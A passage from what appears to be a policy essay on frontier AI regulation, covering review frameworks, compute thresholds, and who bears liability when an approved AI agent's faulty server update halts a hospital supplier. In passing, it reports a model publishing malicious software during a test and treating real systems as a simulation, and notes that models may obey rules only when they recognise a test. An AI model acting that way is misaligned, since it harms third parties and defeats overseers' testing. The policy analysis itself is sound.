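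These comparisons include the costs of regulation but not its benefits. A frontier developer's report to the federal government does not help a person whose bank uses a simple scoring program to refuse loans unfairly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses need rules, and their proposal excludes narrow systems like that one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider two objections to their approach. The first is that a developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the $1 billion threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. They concede that they have no very good answer to it. This objection matters more now than in 2025, because anyone can download a model as skilled at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

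*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. SB 53 bases its threshold on both compute and revenue. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a forecast that only about ten models will exceed SB 53's compute threshold by 2026.

The most sensible division is to regulate frontier development through the largest companies and deployers through a few narrow rules. The burden of a rule on uses depends on its breadth. HB 1709 would have forced thousands of businesses to write assessments of harmless decisions. A rule that agents need approval before installing software on a live claims server requires no assessment, and it places no burden on a company whose agents only summarise documents.

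### Do secret or uncertain rules favour incumbents?

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its review framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers because officials largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings.

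A company that knows the criteria can run similar tests months earlier, fix what fails and choose a launch date, rather than risk discovering a problem during its 30-day review. Most small firms lose nothing today, because the review covers only the most capable closed models. Not knowing the criteria hurts companies just behind the frontier and the investors deciding whether to fund them. Nobody has measured this effect, but Stern's finding that published guidelines shorten approval makes it credible. The government could publish the definitions, procedure and timetable while keeping its hacking questions secret, as an examination board does.

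Uncertainty also harms companies that no regulator has singled out. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find mixed evidence on whether regulation itself suppresses innovation, but much more consistent evidence that unclear rules deter investment, especially for small firms. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized businesses about their difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and only 8% named bureaucracy or duplication.

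Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, fears that a US review could expand as China's rules did. China began by requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and its regulators later withheld approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI instead. China's censorship makes it an extreme comparison, but a developer planning a two-year project has to consider what a future administration might demand. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for refusal would reduce that risk. Voluntary testing offers less protection than Loesel suggests, since the June export controls applied to Anthropic even though it was already cooperating with CAISI.

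### Can regulation increase adoption?

Businesses may buy more AI if they can trust it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) is cautious about new regulation but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. Lorica thinks credible independent assessments could help technology chiefs compare models and help insurers assess risk. They might also help small companies compete, because an unknown software firm with a respected certificate could win a customer who would otherwise choose a famous brand. These benefits are plausible, but they have not yet been measured. The closest measured evidence is about privacy rules, which some studies link to small gains in consumer trust, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen.

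Preventing expensive incidents could be worth more. California's privacy agency projects that its rules will bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, against costs of $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The agency expects most of the benefit to come from audits and risk assessments reducing crime. The rules would pay for themselves even if only 2% of the projected benefit appeared, though the forecast mainly concerns ordinary cybersecurity. There is no comparable estimate for licensing or action limits.

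Two cases suggest that legal pressure can also change what researchers work on. Rogers found more safety-related research in patents after devices lost their legal protection, although the pressure came from lawsuits after regulators had relaxed their review. The GDPR increased demand for privacy technology. For AI there is only an anecdote, in which Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier within weeks while the export controls kept Fable 5 off the market.

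Action limits might lead to more controllable agents, but this is untested and would depend on how regulators wrote the limits. A cap on the number of actions would reward developers whose agents pack ten operations into one script, which is harder to supervise. If only irreversible actions required approval, developers would instead have a reason to build agents that back up a server before updating it, so that an engineer can undo a faulty update.

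## Who is accountable when an approved or restricted system causes harm?

Suppose the small software firm also sells its maintenance agent to a company that supplies hospitals with surgical kits. At three in the morning, the agent sends a request to install a newer library on the supplier's ordering server, and the engineer on duty approves it after eight seconds. The library corrupts both the stock records and the backup the engineer would need to undo the update. The supplier ships nothing for three days, and hospitals postpone 400 operations.

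Suppose a model causes harm after a regulator licensed it, an auditor checked its developer, and an engineer approved its installation. Almost everyone involved can point to someone else's approval.

| Party | What it may have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | How often its model picks incompatible software | Improved the model or warned customers |
| Software firm | That it had never tested the agent on an ordering server | Tested on a copy and protected the backup |
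| Hospital supplier (the deployer) | That hospitals depend on the server | Kept a spare server and more staff at night |
| Engineer | That the request concerned a live server | Refused, or waited until morning |
| Auditor | Which tests the developer had skipped | Reported the gap |
| Regulator | The evidence in the licence application | Refused the licence or attached conditions |

### Rules written for people in control

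*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU AI Act and the rules on data protection, financial services and online platforms. These rules assume that a company can assess and control the risks of its own work, that people make the decisions, and that those people can explain them afterwards. An agent weakens all three assumptions. The supplier gives it a goal, such as keeping a server running, but the agent chooses the steps, and its explanation for choosing them may be plausible but wrong.

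It makes most sense to hold a party responsible if it both knew about a risk and could control it. Here the developer knows the model, the software firm set the permissions, and only the supplier knows how much the hospitals need the server. But companies may keep such knowledge confidential or fail to notice a risk they created. Reed and colleagues would hold the deployer mainly responsible but give its suppliers a share, based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft helped fund the research, though that conclusion is hardly in the interest of a large technology supplier.

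Regulators have already rejected the defence that an automated system, rather than the organisation using it, is to blame for harm. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority replied that an organisation is responsible for a system it chooses to use.

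Reed and colleagues also warn that careful monitoring can count against a company because it produces evidence for the regulator. A company may therefore prefer not to know about problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that good documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Much depends on how courts treat missing records. If a judge may assume that missing logs would have hurt the company's case, the company no longer benefits from not knowing.

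### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, the hospitals would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their losses. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a test server costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $6 million shutdown from 2% to 1%. The server would prevent an average of $60,000 of harm a year, so going without it looks careless.

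Negligence is harder to prove if nobody could have foreseen the mistake, which may be true of many AI errors. Foreseeability is less of a problem here, because engineers know that updates sometimes break servers.

A court also needs a standard for judging the agent's own work. Reed and colleagues suggest that the agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses a similar standard, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". Under such a standard, the hospitals could ask experienced engineers whether they would have installed that library on a live server at night.

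The standard is workable, but it doesn't account for the number of updates installed. An engineer who installs 200 updates a year and ruins 1 in 1,000 causes a shutdown every five years. An agent that ruins 1 in 2,000 is twice as reliable, but if it installs 20,000 a year for many customers, it causes ten shutdowns a year.

Under strict liability, the hospitals would have to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. They would not have to work out what went wrong inside a model. Courts have long applied this rule to dangerous work such as blasting. However, a careful developer pays as much for an accident as a careless one, although it should have fewer accidents. Product liability is another option, but the claimant usually has to show that a product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning.

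### What each instrument adds to the evidence

An action limit produces a log of what the agent proposed, what the engineer saw and how long the engineer took to answer. The log would also show whether the supplier had switched off the checkpoint, but not why the agent chose the library.

An evaluation produces a record of what the developer knew. Suppose the developer's tests had found that the model chose an incompatible library in 1 of every 50 updates. If the developer had told its customers, the software firm would have had a strong reason to test every update on a copy of the server. If the developer had hidden the result, the hospitals could argue that it failed to warn people. A developer that never ran the test might be in a better legal position than one that hid the result, which is a good argument for making the test compulsory.

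A deployment restriction can make fault much easier to prove. If a regulator had banned agents from installing software on servers that hospitals rely on, a supplier whose agent did so would plainly have broken the rule. In many US states, breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself. A ban in the developer's terms of service would mainly help the developer blame the supplier. It would help the hospitals less because they aren't parties to that contract.

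A licence proves that the regulator saw some evidence and accepted it. The licence can weaken the hospitals' case if the law lets a company use the approval as a defence.

### Should obeying the rules be a defence?

In common law countries, courts usually treat compliance with regulation as evidence of care but not as a complete defense, because the rules may set only a minimum. Several American bills would give compliance more weight.

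The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would therefore not be liable for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness. The bill went back to a committee in May 2026. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill that would shield developers from liability if they publish information about their models. California's SB 813 links some legal immunity to certification by independent safety panels, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

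There is a decent case for a limited defence. It rewards companies that follow the rules, and a regulator that has studied a model for months may judge its risks better than a jury that has seen only the accident. But the regulator depends on what the developer tells it. Rogers's study of medical devices is also a reason for caution, because serious accidents declined after some devices lost the legal protection that came with clearance.

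Following official guidance often reduces the penalty even when it is not a formal defence. Reed and colleagues find that, in practice, duties that look absolute in British financial and data protection rules are closer to "due diligence".

The fairest compromise is a defence that covers only the risks the developer disclosed and the regulator examined. The frontier developer could cite its licence in defending a claim about a hacking risk that officials had tested. The software firm couldn't cite that licence, because nobody had reviewed its agent's permissions. A company that concealed evidence would lose the defence, just as certification did not protect Boeing from having to pay for its fraud over the 737 MAX.

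### Liability in current bills

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues report. The hospitals and their patients are third parties, but it is unclear whether the faulty update was an unintended action, because the engineer approved the installation and only its result was unintended. If the law covered unintended results, frontier developers would have to pay for ordinary mistakes by every agent built on their models, including mistakes that the software firm could have prevented cheaply. A rule limited to unintended actions would still cover cases like Claude Mythos 5 publishing malicious software during a test. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, so they have time to define "unintended action".

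Other federal proposals would also make it easier to sue developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would do this for third parties harmed by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a duty could spare the hospitals from arguing over whether a developer owes any care to strangers. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

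The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Under the bill, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give the hospital supplier a reason to care who made its agent's model, especially if the developer was a foreign company that had published the weights.

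States may act sooner, and Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that they have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress doesn't. One of the Future of Life Institute's (2026) two model state bills would make frontier developers, but not deployers or users, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. For open-weight models, the bill covers reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. It is one of the few proposals that would hold developers liable for harm from published weights, which nobody can recall. But a three-day shutdown at one supplier probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the bill.

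The Future of Life Institute's other bill treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else has substantially and unforeseeably altered it. It also allows joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party. Suppose the hospitals lose $8 million, and a court assigns half the blame to the software firm, 30% to the supplier and 20% to the developer. The software firm owes $4 million but has only $1 million. If each party paid only its own share, the hospitals would receive $5 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the missing $3 million from the supplier or the developer. This protects victims well, but rich companies will sometimes pay for other parties' mistakes.

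### The engineer who approved the update

The engineer is the easiest person to blame because the log records who approved the request and when. But a reviewer has real control only with enough information, expertise, authority and practical ability to act. The engineer had the authority to refuse, but little else if the request named only the library and its version and was the forty-fourth that night.

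An employer normally pays for its employees' mistakes at work, so the engineer probably wouldn't owe the hospitals money. The engineer could still lose their job, and the supplier could use the approval to argue that human error caused the shutdown. A company might even add checkpoints so that it can make this argument, knowing that nobody can judge the requests.

A law could prevent this by counting an approval in the company's favour only if the company shows that its reviewers can catch mistakes. The evidence would come from planting faulty requests and seeing how many the reviewers catch. If the supplier's engineers caught only 2 of 20, its managers knew the checkpoint didn't work.

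British financial regulation makes named senior managers personally responsible for how their firms perform. This is better than holding the engineer responsible, because the manager who left one person to approve every request overnight had far more control over the outcome. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the law assign liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. A company is usually the better choice, since it can change the system and pay for the harm.

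### Could the agent have its own legal duties?

*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require designers to build agents that obey them. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order, even from its owner. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its owner, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Current models can read and interpret statutes themselves, whereas earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into code.

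The agent would have duties but no rights, so it wouldn't be a legal person. It also couldn't pay damages, so the hospitals would still need a company to sue. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to prevent harm. It is most useful where lawsuits work badly, such as in government, where officials and the state often have immunity. Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent for high-stakes uses of this kind would first have to show that it follows the law, which amounts to a licence for a particular use.

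This could stop the maintenance agent from emailing customer records to a stranger. It would do little about the faulty update, which was careless but not obviously illegal. An agent can also misjudge the facts. Claude Mythos 5 treated real systems as part of a simulation, and an agent that believes its target is fictional may not think any law applies. Testers would also face the familiar problem that a model might obey the law only because it has recognised a test.

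### Insurance as a private regulator

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the software firm has $2 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $40 million of harm. The expected harm is $400,000 a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $20,000. A precaution that costs $100,000 and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $200,000 a year, but the firm's expected loss by only $10,000. The firm, which lawyers would call "judgment-proof", therefore has no financial reason to take the precaution.

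Insurance can correct this. If an insurer covered the full $40 million and set the premium equal to the expected harm, taking the precaution would cut the premium from $400,000 to $200,000, so the firm would take it. But the firm wouldn't choose to pay $400,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000, so the law would have to require the insurance.

Insurance also creates moral hazard: people take less care once someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, make them pay part of each loss, refuse cover and fund safety research. They have sometimes failed by underpricing risks to win customers, or by encouraging customers to comply superficially and hide information.

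Trout finds the most potential in cases where a catastrophe hurts people other than the customer. When a product harms its buyers, they go elsewhere, so the seller already has a reason to be careful. The patients whose operations the hospitals postponed never chose the agent and can't take their business away from the software firm. Frontier developers are also racing for market share, and their safety research benefits rivals who didn't pay for it.

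Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover them, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers in a mutual would pay for each other's accidents and so have a reason to monitor each other. The law would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer instead. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The plan is worth trying as an addition to regulation, but it is untested for AI, and rivals who own an insurer together might agree to monitor each other leniently.

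Very large or unprecedented harms are hard to insure. Insurers rely on pooling many independent risks. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of an accident, an insurer can expect between about 80 and 120 claims in most years. If all 10,000 use agents built on one frontier model, a single flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. There are also too few frontier developers to spread the risk among, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on.

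A cap on insurance cover also limits the insurer's incentive to prevent harm. An insurer that owes at most $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether an attack does $10 billion of damage or $500 billion. A government could promise to pay the rest, but developers that expected this would have less reason to be careful. Neither liability nor insurance would do much about a catastrophe that killed most of the people who might sue, so the law has to prevent such harms.

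### Auditors, regulators and the people who report them

The hospitals might also sue the auditor, but a court would need to know what a competent audit looks like. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal blueprint from OpenAI, notes that third-party audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. Until those methods exist, auditors should at least publish what they tested, what they couldn't see and what the developer removed from their reports. An auditor that hid a known danger should share the liability.

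A regulator could make auditors more independent of developers by assigning them to developers and collecting their fees from the industry. Under the June draft of the federal frontier bill, private verifiers would report to the government at least twice a year. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. A judge would then hear both sides, whereas no one did so before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

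Regulators are rarely held liable for bad decisions. In the United States, people generally can't sue a federal agency over a judgement that the law left to its discretion. That immunity is sensible, because officials who feared lawsuits would refuse almost everything. Public criticism already pushes them towards refusal, since patients affected by a hospital supplier's shutdown are easier to identify than people who would have benefited from a delayed model.

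A regulator should publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, apart from details that would help attackers. Approvals and refusals should also both be open to appeal. Nobody involved in an application has a reason to challenge its approval, so the law could let outsiders with a direct interest, such as a hospital association, ask for a review.

Whistleblowers also need legal protection. DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the June federal draft would have banned retaliation against them. California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The law's specific protections apply to employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A support engineer at the software firm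 who noticed, a month before the shutdown, that the agent could overwrite its own backups would not qualify for them.
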